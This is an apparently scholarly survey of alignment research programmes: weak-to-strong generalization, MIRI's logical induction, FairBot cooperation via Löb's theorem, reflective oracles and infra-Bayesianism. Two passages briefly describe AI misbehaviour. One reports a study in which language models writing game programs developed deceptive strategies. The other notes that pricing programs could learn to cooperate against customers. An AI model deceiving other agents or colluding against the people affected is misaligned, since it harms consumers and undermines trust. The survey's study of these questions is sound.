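The experiment can be run without the rest of the Superalignment plan. It works with any two models of different ability, requires no human labellers and produces a score, and OpenAI published the code. Burns and colleagues described their problem as a special type of weakly supervised learning, the established field of training models on unreliable labels, so researchers in that field could judge the results without any view on superhuman AI. The $10 million in grants that OpenAI announced for this and related topics in December 2023 may also have helped.

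The papers by Lang and colleagues and by Charikar and colleagues appeared in May 2024, the month the team closed, so work on them must have started earlier. The papers from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence that the experiment outlasted the team.

Some of them still addressed the safety problem. Zeinalpour and Najafi begin with the need for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model already knows an answer. It tests the classifier on unfamiliar subjects because superalignment would involve new and complex tasks.

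Other researchers borrowed only the question about labels. Li and Cai present weak-to-strong generalization as a common phenomenon in machine learning. Their weak teachers include simple rules and human experts as well as models. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) uses PGR in a statistical study of linear regression. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses the term for training with scarce data and describes a weaker learner with a stronger teacher, the reverse of the original meaning.

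Burns and colleagues wanted others to make the experiment more like the real problem, for example by using human teachers or by checking whether a reward model trained this way stays reliable when optimised against. The theoretical papers are mostly about when a student filters out its teacher's errors, whoever the teacher is. This question about wrong labels is well posed and seems to have been taken up more widely than the safety problem, although an answer could still be useful for safety.

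Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, two of the original authors, have stayed closer to the original plan. Both were working with Anthropic by April 2026, when they co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with Wen, Qiu and others. The paper used PGR to score AI agents doing alignment research.

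## Logical induction, and the programme to found a theory of agents

OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment spread partly because anyone with two models could run it. Logical induction, the theory of probabilities for unproved mathematical claims, lacks that advantage because it is a definition and a set of theorems, and the algorithm that satisfies the definition is far too slow to use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, produced logical induction while trying to build a mathematical theory of reasoning and agency. MIRI parted with the team doing this work in 2024, mainly because its leaders thought time was running out. Few outsiders appear to have built on the theorems.

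### The bet on theory first

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided the assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, "agent foundations" research became a focus in 2013.

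MIRI launched a formal agenda in December 2014 with *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Six supporting papers covered problems such as how an AI could remain open to correction, how an ideal agent would make decisions, and how a self-improving agent could reason reliably about its successors. MIRI thought smarter-than-human AI might be decades away, but the problems looked hard enough to justify starting early.

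Nobody knew how such systems would work. In MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, this is the reason for starting with basic concepts and theory, which might help engineers whatever the design turned out to be. The core bet was that safe AI needs a mathematical theory of reasoning and agency first. The overview paper of the same title, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists logical uncertainty as one of four problems in designing highly reliable agents. (The programme also led to theorems about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, and about reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that consult them.)

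### Uncertainty about what already follows

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) imagine a computer that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. Someone who knows the program may still be unsure what it will print. Observing the world won't help, because the answer already follows from what they know and they only need more time to think.

Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. In formal logic, a provable statement follows from any other, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would also have to be certain that the digit is a 7. The theory describes only reasoners who know every consequence of what they know.

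An AI that reasons about computer programs, including itself, can't be such a reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues expected practical systems to rely on shortcuts and approximations. They thought these systems would be easier to make reliable if engineers could compare them with an ideal method known to behave well.

### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents stands for a probability of 40%. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds to the list of proved claims, and the reasoner sets new prices.

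A trader is a strategy for buying and selling at these prices. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Traders may sell shares they don't own, in which case they owe the payout.

Suppose that a claim and its negation each cost 40 cents.

| Shares bought | Cost | Profit if the claim is true | Profit if it is false |
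|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | $0.40 | $0.60 | −$0.40 |
| The negation | $0.40 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| Both | $0.80 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

A trader that buys both the claim and its negation gains 20 cents without knowing what the claim is about. If the prices never change, buying one pair a day earns $20 in 100 days, and the profit keeps growing. A trader that buys only the claim each day could be up $60 or down $40 after 100 days, and its possible loss keeps growing as long as the claim remains unsettled.

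The formal definition measures the value of a trader's holdings in every "plausible world", meaning any assignment of true and false to all claims that agrees with everything proved so far and respects logical words such as "not" and "and". If a trader holds one share in a claim and one in its negation, then in each plausible world exactly one of the two pays out. The pair therefore counts as worth $1 immediately, even if nobody ever settles the claim.

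Consider a trader's total profit or loss after each day, as valued in each world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken across all days and plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it, and such a market is called a logical inductor.

The trader's profit need not ever be paid out. Suppose that the price of a claim that nobody can prove or refute kept falling towards zero. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but it would own more and more shares, each worth $1 in a plausible world where the claim is true. This counts as exploitation, so a logical inductor never becomes certain that such a claim is false.

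However, the criterion allows mistakes that last for a limited time. If the two 40-cent prices lasted for a million days, the trader buying one pair a day would gain $200,000, which is still finite.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended ordinary probability theory with a stricter version of this argument, in which no bookmaker should be able to guarantee a profit from a rational person's bets. But a bookmaker could do so by knowing one logical fact that the person hadn't worked out. Garrabrant and colleagues made the standard achievable for a reasoner with limited time by considering only efficient traders with limited losses.

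### How the algorithm sets prices

Such prices are difficult to set because traders react to them. For example, a claim might read "the price of this claim today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the claim is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise the share is worth nothing. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells at 50 cents or above would profit whatever the price was.

The definition rules this out by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then make no trade at some price in between.

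For example, a trader might order 1 − p − q shares each of a claim and its negation, where p and q are their prices in dollars and a negative order means selling. If both prices are 40 cents, it buys 0.2 shares of each, and if both are 60 cents, it sells 0.2 shares of each. It stops trading when the prices add up to $1, whether they are 50 and 50 cents or 90 and 10. Its trades push the prices toward that total, while other traders work out whether the claim is true.

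To show that suitable prices always exist, the proof adds the size of a trader's order to each price, keeping the result between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit.

Repeating the adjustment may never find these prices. In the example, prices of 40 cents would rise to 60, fall back to 40, and keep alternating. The algorithm instead tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader can gain almost nothing.

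The algorithm must also handle infinitely many traders, so it combines them into a single trading firm. It numbers the traders and lets trader k start on day k. For each trader k and whole-number budget b, the firm includes a copy of the trader and reduces the copy's orders whenever the copy might otherwise lose more than $b. The firm then divides the copy's orders by 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ.

On day n, the algorithm chooses prices at which the whole firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, so its gains over all days add up to less than $1. After the division, all the copies together can lose at most $2.

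These two limits also cap what any one copy can gain. Take trader 3 with a budget of $2, whose orders the firm divides by 2⁵, or 32. If this copy were ever more than $96 up, it would contribute more than $3 to the firm. The firm would then be more than $1 up even if every other copy had lost its whole budget, and the prices make a gain that large impossible. The same reasoning caps every copy's gains. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, its copy with a large enough budget could too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

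### What the theorems guarantee

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner of this kind. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. Many of the proofs work by describing a trader that could exploit any market without the property.

By the convergence theorem, the price of every claim eventually settles. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 and sell it at 60, gaining 20 cents each time.

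The settled prices are also coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Provable claims end up at $1 and refutable ones at $0. If two claims can't both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices, so the prices of a claim and its negation add up to $1.

A much simpler method could get the proved and refuted claims right by waiting for the proofs, but logical inductors can also learn patterns before the proofs arrive. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but take vastly longer for each new input, with no general proof covering all inputs. For large enough n, a logical inductor is confident by day n that the output for input n will be 0, 1 or 2, even if running the program would take far longer. The paper compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

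If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give each one a 10% chance of being a 7. It is also well calibrated, in that about 80% of the claims it gives a probability near 80% turn out to be true. This guarantee applies only to sequences of claims that deduction eventually proves or disproves, and only if the proportion of true ones converges. In one of the paper's examples, the claims come in ever larger groups, and an unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the claims in a group are true or all are false. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each claim, but it will look badly calibrated after a billion true claims in a row.

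The self-trust theorem concerns what a logical inductor expects of its future beliefs. Even if it now considers a claim unlikely, the probability it gives the claim on the condition that it will later assign it more than 95% is at least about 95%. In other words, it expects to change its mind for good reasons. Paradoxical claims are an exception. Given a series of claims that each read "my price on day n will be below 80 cents", it learns to set prices so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side they will fall on.

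No algorithm can have all 17 properties. For instance, some writers wanted a reasoner to become certain of a general rule after seeing every example of it. If a program runs forever but this can't be proved, a logical inductor learns not to expect the program to stop within any particular length of time that the inductor can compute, but it never becomes certain that the program will run forever.

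### Why the algorithm is impractical

Each day the algorithm simulates one more trader and tests possible prices against every combination of truth values for the claims involved. With 30 claims, there are more than a billion combinations. The algorithm may also have to try an enormous number of prices before it finds suitable ones.

A better algorithm could be faster, but none could be guaranteed to learn by a date that one can calculate in advance. Suppose that a formula gave a deadline for every claim and every threshold below $1, so that the price of a provable claim would stay above the threshold after the deadline. To find out whether a claim was provable, one could look for a proof while watching for a price at or below some threshold after its deadline. One search or the other would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable claim settles below $1. This would be a general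 method for deciding what is provable, and logicians have shown that none exists for theories strong enough to describe computer programs.

Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compared the inductors to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no computer can carry out but which takes the same basic approach as practical methods that combine many predictors. They suggested trying a small version with very simple traders on a limited range of problems. They also thought theorists could immediately use logical inductors in game theory and economics, in place of reasoners who know every consequence of their beliefs.

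The theory also left gaps in MIRI's agenda. A logical inductor can't choose which questions to work on, and it doesn't make decisions. To choose between actions, an agent may have to predict what would happen if it took an action that its own program rules out. Garrabrant and colleagues had no guarantee that a logical inductor's predictions would be sensible in such cases.

### How MIRI changed course

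MIRI began to divide its efforts before the paper came out. In July 2016 it announced a second agenda, focused on machine learning, in *New paper* (2016). It planned to spend about half of its research time on this agenda, although the same announcement promised news of "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty". From 2017 to 2020 it focused mainly on different projects that involved much more engineering.

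In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant the engineering-heavy projects, not agent foundations. The agent foundations team stayed the same size over the next two years, and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI announced in its June 2024 newsletter that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had originally sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about this type of work producing significant results in time. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

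Expectations about when artificial general intelligence would arrive had changed. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers gave estimates, and the median was nine years away. A shorter deadline does more harm to an agenda that must produce a complete theory before engineers can use it than to one whose methods are useful immediately.

But time can't be the whole explanation. A commenter on the newsletter asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause wouldn't fund research that could use the extra time. Someone replied on MIRI's behalf that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular.

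Others thought that MIRI was giving up too easily. A commenter on the strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. If so, their lack of success would be weak evidence about whether the problem can be solved. The commenter added that theoretical breakthroughs, such as Einstein's in 1905, can come suddenly. This is a fair argument against treating the core bet as refuted, but it gives less reason to expect a breakthrough within a decade.

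### Who has used logical induction

Using the theory doesn't require any view about AI. Logicians can check the proofs by their usual standards, and the betting argument is familiar to philosophers of probability. The main paper runs to more than 120 pages, but in 2017 the same five authors published a short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, at a conference on rationality and knowledge. The short version made the theory easier to learn, but it isn't evidence that others adopted it.

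The closest thing to a successor is the theory of bounded inductive rationality, which Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer presented at the same conference in 2023. It covers decisions as well as beliefs, and replaces traders with hypotheses that recommend actions and promise rewards. A rational agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those that deliver the promised rewards. Such an agent learns, for example, to value a bet on unpredictable digits of π at its average payout. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer also studied what happens when several of these agents play games with one another, the kind of application Garrabrant and colleagues had hoped for.

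Their paper adapts the approach of logical induction but has its own definition and proofs. Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, but Demski was still at MIRI, so the paper is only partly the work of outsiders.

Other work discusses the theory without building on it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty and restates the algorithm in detail, but develops a different kind of bet for claims that may never be settled. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, only describes logical induction as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty, though this may attract new users.

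Philosophers are also still working on the underlying question. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) show in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that several natural ways of assigning probabilities to arithmetical claims give results that no computer could calculate. Even their most natural weaker version is not computable. Logical induction faces the same limit, since a computer can calculate each day's prices but not, in general, the values they settle on. But the problem Mercier and colleagues address is much older than MIRI's theory, so their interest in it is not evidence that others have taken up the theory.

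Of these later works, only the 2023 one clearly builds on logical induction, so Oesterheld and Conitzer are the only definite outside users among their authors. A full search of philosophy and theoretical computer science would probably find more. Even so, steering vectors led to much more follow-up work, and Turner could count dozens of papers within two years.

Influence on how people think is harder to measure. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said, speaking personally, that many of the team's ideas had become "foundational to discussions of agency" in the wider field. That could be true of the programme as a whole even if hardly anyone uses logical induction.

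Whether logical induction has outlasted its agenda depends partly on when the agenda lost support. The 2023 paper came six years after MIRI moved its main focus elsewhere but a year before the team left, and one of the paper's authors was on that team. The 2026 introduction for mathematicians came after the team had left, and shows that people still think the theory is worth teaching. Neither is strong evidence that outsiders still use the theory.

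## Cooperation between programs that can read each other, and reflective oracles

MIRI's programme also produced two results about games, and both have clearer uses outside the institute than logical induction does. The first shows how programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a game where theorists would normally expect them not to. The second introduces the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that lets rational agents predict one another without contradiction. Researchers published new work on both in late 2025, more than a year after the agent foundations team left MIRI.

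### The prisoner's dilemma between programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs (the first number is the first player's):

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
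| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own score by one point and lowers the other's by two. If they play only once and have no reputation to protect, the usual conclusion is that rational players will both defect. They then get one point each, although they could have had two each by both cooperating.

The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. In the 1980s R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004 and defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of this program are an example, because each player gets 2 points, and a player who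 submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and points out that its cooperation is fragile. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, or if one is in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance. Running the opponent's code to see what it does is no better, because two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

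### Why two FairBots cooperate

The 2014 paper, which grew out of a MIRI workshop, replaces the test for identical code with a search for a proof. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also describe programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

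When FairBot plays against FairBot, the two programs cooperate. This outcome is much less obvious, because each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that both searches must fail. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable in Peano arithmetic, then P is true", then it also proves P. We expect the quoted statement to hold for every P, but Peano arithmetic can prove it only when it can also prove P itself.

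The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Logicians have a standard way to construct such self-referring sentences.

1. Suppose that S is provable. Then the axioms also prove that S is provable, and the two together give P. So P is provable.
2. The axioms can reproduce this reasoning, so they prove "if S is provable, then P is provable".
3. By assumption they also prove "if P is provable, then P". Together with step 2, this gives "if S is provable, then P".
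4. That is equivalent to S, so the axioms have now proved S.
5. They can therefore prove that S is provable, and by step 3 they prove P.

To apply the theorem, let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and let B be the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
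2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can get from it a proof of A and a proof of B.
3. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. Step 3 follows from the programs' code and basic logic, so Peano arithmetic can prove it. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. The result depends on what the programs search for. If each program instead defected when it could prove that the other would defect, and otherwise cooperated, then by the same argument both would defect.

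The derivation depends only on what the programs do, so two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different languages or, within limits, different axioms. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

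| Program | Exact copy of itself | Same program, written differently | Program that always cooperates | Program that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot's second proof needs an extra axiom, which states that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that this program cooperates. Peano arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, because that would also prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency.

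No program does best against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with everyone else.

### From ideal provers to language models

FairBot as described could not run on a computer, because it might search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. Critch, who was then at MIRI, limited the search to proofs of at most k characters. He proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and used it to show that two limited FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. If k is too small for either to complete a proof, both defect. The result also covers pairs of quite different programs, provided each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will and allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

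A large enough k could still be far too large to use in practice. Even with only two symbols, there are about 10⁹⁰ texts of 300 characters, so a program can't check them all. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld published a method that needs less computation. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, such as 5%, and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average, and both cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and a proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other.

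Language models can now write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models predict what other programs will do, and studied the strategies that emerged when models played in pairs or in simulated evolution. Some strategies were cooperative, some deceptive, and some maximised the program's own payoff. The experiment uses Tennenholtz's setting, which is older than FairBot, so it is only weak evidence that people are using the MIRI result.

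*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) borrows more directly. An appendix defines FairBot, repeats the argument from Löb's theorem, and uses it to show that two FairBots form an equilibrium. This use is real but modest, since it is an example in an appendix.

### How a reflective oracle removes the circularity

FairBot can cooperate because there is a consistent answer to what both programs will do. Some games have no consistent answer unless the players act randomly. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose both players are programs that use no randomness and predict each other perfectly. If the first shows heads, the second will show tails, but then the first should have shown tails. Every pair of choices leads to a similar contradiction.

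The usual solution is for each player to choose heads with 50% probability. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, were dissatisfied with how the standard theory reaches this answer. The theory treats players as special objects that a game's description has to list, although real players are as much a part of the physical world as rocks or clouds. The three researchers wanted agents that could reason about other agents as an ordinary part of their surroundings.

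In computer science, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers programs' questions, including ones no computer could answer. The best-known kind determines whether a program will ever stop. A program using it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other programs that also consult it, so it wouldn't help here.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. For programs that always finish with a 0 or a 1, the rules are:

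- if the probability is greater than p, the answer is always yes;
- if it is less than p, the answer is always no;
- if it is exactly p, the answer may be random.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were less than ½, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and q would be 1. By the same reasoning, if q were more than ½, q would have to be 0. Only q = ½ is consistent. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case where the rules allow a random answer.

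The same thing happens in matching pennies if each player asks the oracle whether heads has the higher expected payoff. If the second player were more likely to show heads, the first would always show heads, and the second would then always show tails. The only consistent result is that both show heads half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. They used a fixed-point theorem to show that reflective oracles exist, as Garrabrant and colleagues later did for the prices in logical induction.

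### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a result about players who learn about each other over many rounds. Each player starts with a probability for every strategy the other might be using, updates these probabilities after each round, and plays the best response. If each player's starting probabilities contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give the other's actual strategy some probability, however small, then their play will come close to a Nash equilibrium.

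It is hard to find a large set of strategies that contains a best response to any beliefs about which of them the other players will use, because the best response is often more complicated than anything in the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example of a small set that does. Suppose each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates until some chosen round, or until the other defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about when the other will stop cooperating is a strategy of the same kind. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be in the set.

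Leike and colleagues took the set of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out, which includes every strategy available to an ordinary computer. It also includes the best responses, because a program can use the oracle to find out which action has the higher expected payoff given its beliefs about the other players. This works even if its opponents do the same, since the oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it.

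No computer can act as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues found one that a computer can approximate. Their algorithm answers the first k questions with an accuracy that improves as k grows, checks the answers for contradictions, and backtracks when it gets stuck. The answers eventually get arbitrarily close to those of a true reflective oracle, but there is no way to know when they are close enough.

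Kalai and Lehrer assume that players know the rules of the game. Without that knowledge, players may never learn to play well, even with a grain of truth. For example, a player might be convinced that any change of habit will lead to a payoff of zero forever, and so never try one and discover that this is false. Leike and colleagues avoided this problem with Thompson sampling, an old method in which a player picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts on it for a while. They proved that players who do this come close to a Nash equilibrium in any game that a computer can run.

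### Reflective oracles in 2025

Leike and Taylor returned to the problem with Wyeth and Hutter in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth et al., 2025). They write that the 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and did not correctly state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They supply the missing proof and extend reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs.

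Earlier impossibility results don't apply to strategies that use a reflective oracle. One of these results, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random strategy in the set, there is a non-random one that always picks an action the random one was reasonably likely to pick. This assumption fails with a reflective oracle because the oracle's own randomness allows strategies that no non-random strategy can follow in this way.

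In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025) also used reflective oracles, to work toward a theory of how AI agents should learn when the agents around them are learning too. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their surroundings, and can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. An agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself can cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. It only needs to have learned that the two behave alike, whereas FairBot would need to read the copy's code.

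Such an agent must consider possible worlds containing agents like itself, which is the grain of truth problem again. Meulemans and colleagues solve it in two ways. The first is a small extension of the existing theory of reflective oracles, which they call a "landmark" construction. The second uses a new oracle. Some programs never produce an output, and a reflective oracle may treat their missing probability as either a 0 or a 1, which can distort an agent's predictions. The new oracle leaves this probability out, but it requires all agents to start with the same beliefs and plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

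None of the Google paper's 13 authors worked on the 2015 and 2016 papers, and they published it 17 months after the agent foundations team left MIRI. The paper is therefore good evidence that reflective oracles have outlasted the programme that produced them.

However, the later work is less independent than it appears from the list of authors. Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind co-wrote both 2025 papers. He had called the grain of truth problem an open question in 2009, and Leike and colleagues thanked him for comments on their 2016 paper. Much of the uptake has therefore come through researchers working on Hutter's theory of ideal agents, and it might have been much smaller if Leike had not worked with him.

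### What made the results usable

Both results answered questions that researchers elsewhere already had. Game theorists had been writing about programs that read each other's code since the 1980s, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem had left a well-known gap. This can't be the whole explanation, because philosophers and logicians had also written about uncertainty in mathematics long before logical induction. But the grain of truth problem came with a precise test of success, namely whether a proposed set of strategies contains its own best responses, whereas logical induction had to satisfy a long list of desired properties, some of which conflicted.

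The results were also easy for outsiders to read. Barasz and colleagues used an established branch of logic, wrote their programs in simple pseudocode, and released software that checks the results. Leike and colleagues included a small dictionary that translates between the terms of game theory and reinforcement learning, such as "player" and "agent". Readers can follow these proofs without having a view about AI risk, and can use them without a computer. The central argument about FairBot is only a few lines long, whereas logical induction takes much longer to learn.

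Barasz and colleagues wrote that their theorems show this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical. FairBot needs an accurate copy of its opponent's code and some assurance that this is the code that will run. Proving anything useful about a large neural network would also be far harder than proving things about a few lines of pseudocode.

Reflective oracles also require all the players to consult the same oracle, and real players have no obvious way to arrange this. The assumption matters most in games with several equilibria. For instance, two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right. A shared oracle determines which side they choose, whereas real drivers have to coordinate on a side themselves.

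Cooperation between programs can be bad for other people. Two shops that compete on price are often in a prisoner's dilemma, and if their pricing programs learned to cooperate, customers would pay more.

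## Three comparison cases: infra-Bayesianism, debate and heuristic estimation

Unlike reflective oracles, which help agents whose hypotheses include the truth about one another, infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator writing as Diffractor introduced it on LessWrong in 2020. People can use its theorems without holding any view about AI risk, but few outsiders do, so it is a test of whether portability is enough. Debate and heuristic estimation are still active agendas, so they may show whether separable results help keep an agenda going.

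### Choosing by the worst case

The usual guarantees that Bayesian learners will learn to act well require a grain of truth, meaning that the learner's prior gives the true environment a nonzero probability. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) consider the grain of truth problem still open for any general and natural set of strategies, despite progress with reflective oracles.

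Infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. The simplest kind is a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. Suppose all we know about a ball drawn from an urn is that its chance of being red is between 0.3 and 0.6. The credal set contains every probability in that range, and an infra-Bayesian agent values each bet at its lowest expected payoff across the set. A bet that pays $1 if the ball is red is worth 30 cents, because the chance of red might be only 0.3. A bet that pays $1 if the ball is not red is worth 40 cents, because the chance of red might be as high as 0.6.

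Holding both bets guarantees $1, but the bets' separate values add up to only 70 cents because each is calculated for a different worst case. The agent also values a bet on a fair coin at 50 cents, so it would rather take that bet than either of the others alone.

Choosing by the worst case can make an agent abandon its own plans when it learns something. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A player bets on either red or black and wins $1 if the ball drawn is the chosen colour or yellow. The table shows each bet's value before the draw and after the player learns that the ball isn't yellow.

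| | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 33 cents | 67 cents |
| Afterwards, ignoring yellow | 33 cents | 0 cents |
| Afterwards, with the infra-Bayesian update | 33 cents | 67 cents |

A player who now ignores yellow will switch to red, because there might be no black balls. But then there would have been 60 yellow balls, and the original bet would probably have won. The infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of what the player would have won in the cases now ruled out, so the player sticks to black.

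### A theorem about imprecise bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees only the outcome of the arm it chose. In Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. One hypothesis is true, but the learner doesn't know which. In each round, an adversary may pick any distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to the chosen arm.

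An arm's value is the lowest average reward that its credal set allows. If V is the value of the best arm, the regret after T rounds is

R = T × V − (expected total reward)

If the arms were the bets on and against red in the first urn, V would be 40 cents. Someone who knew the range could expect to win at least $400 over 1,000 rounds by always betting against red. A learner whose expected winnings were $370 would have a regret of $30.

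Kosoy proved that, for a large class of these problems, a learner can keep its regret roughly proportional to √T, where T is the number of rounds. Over 100 times as many rounds, total regret grows only about tenfold, so the average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

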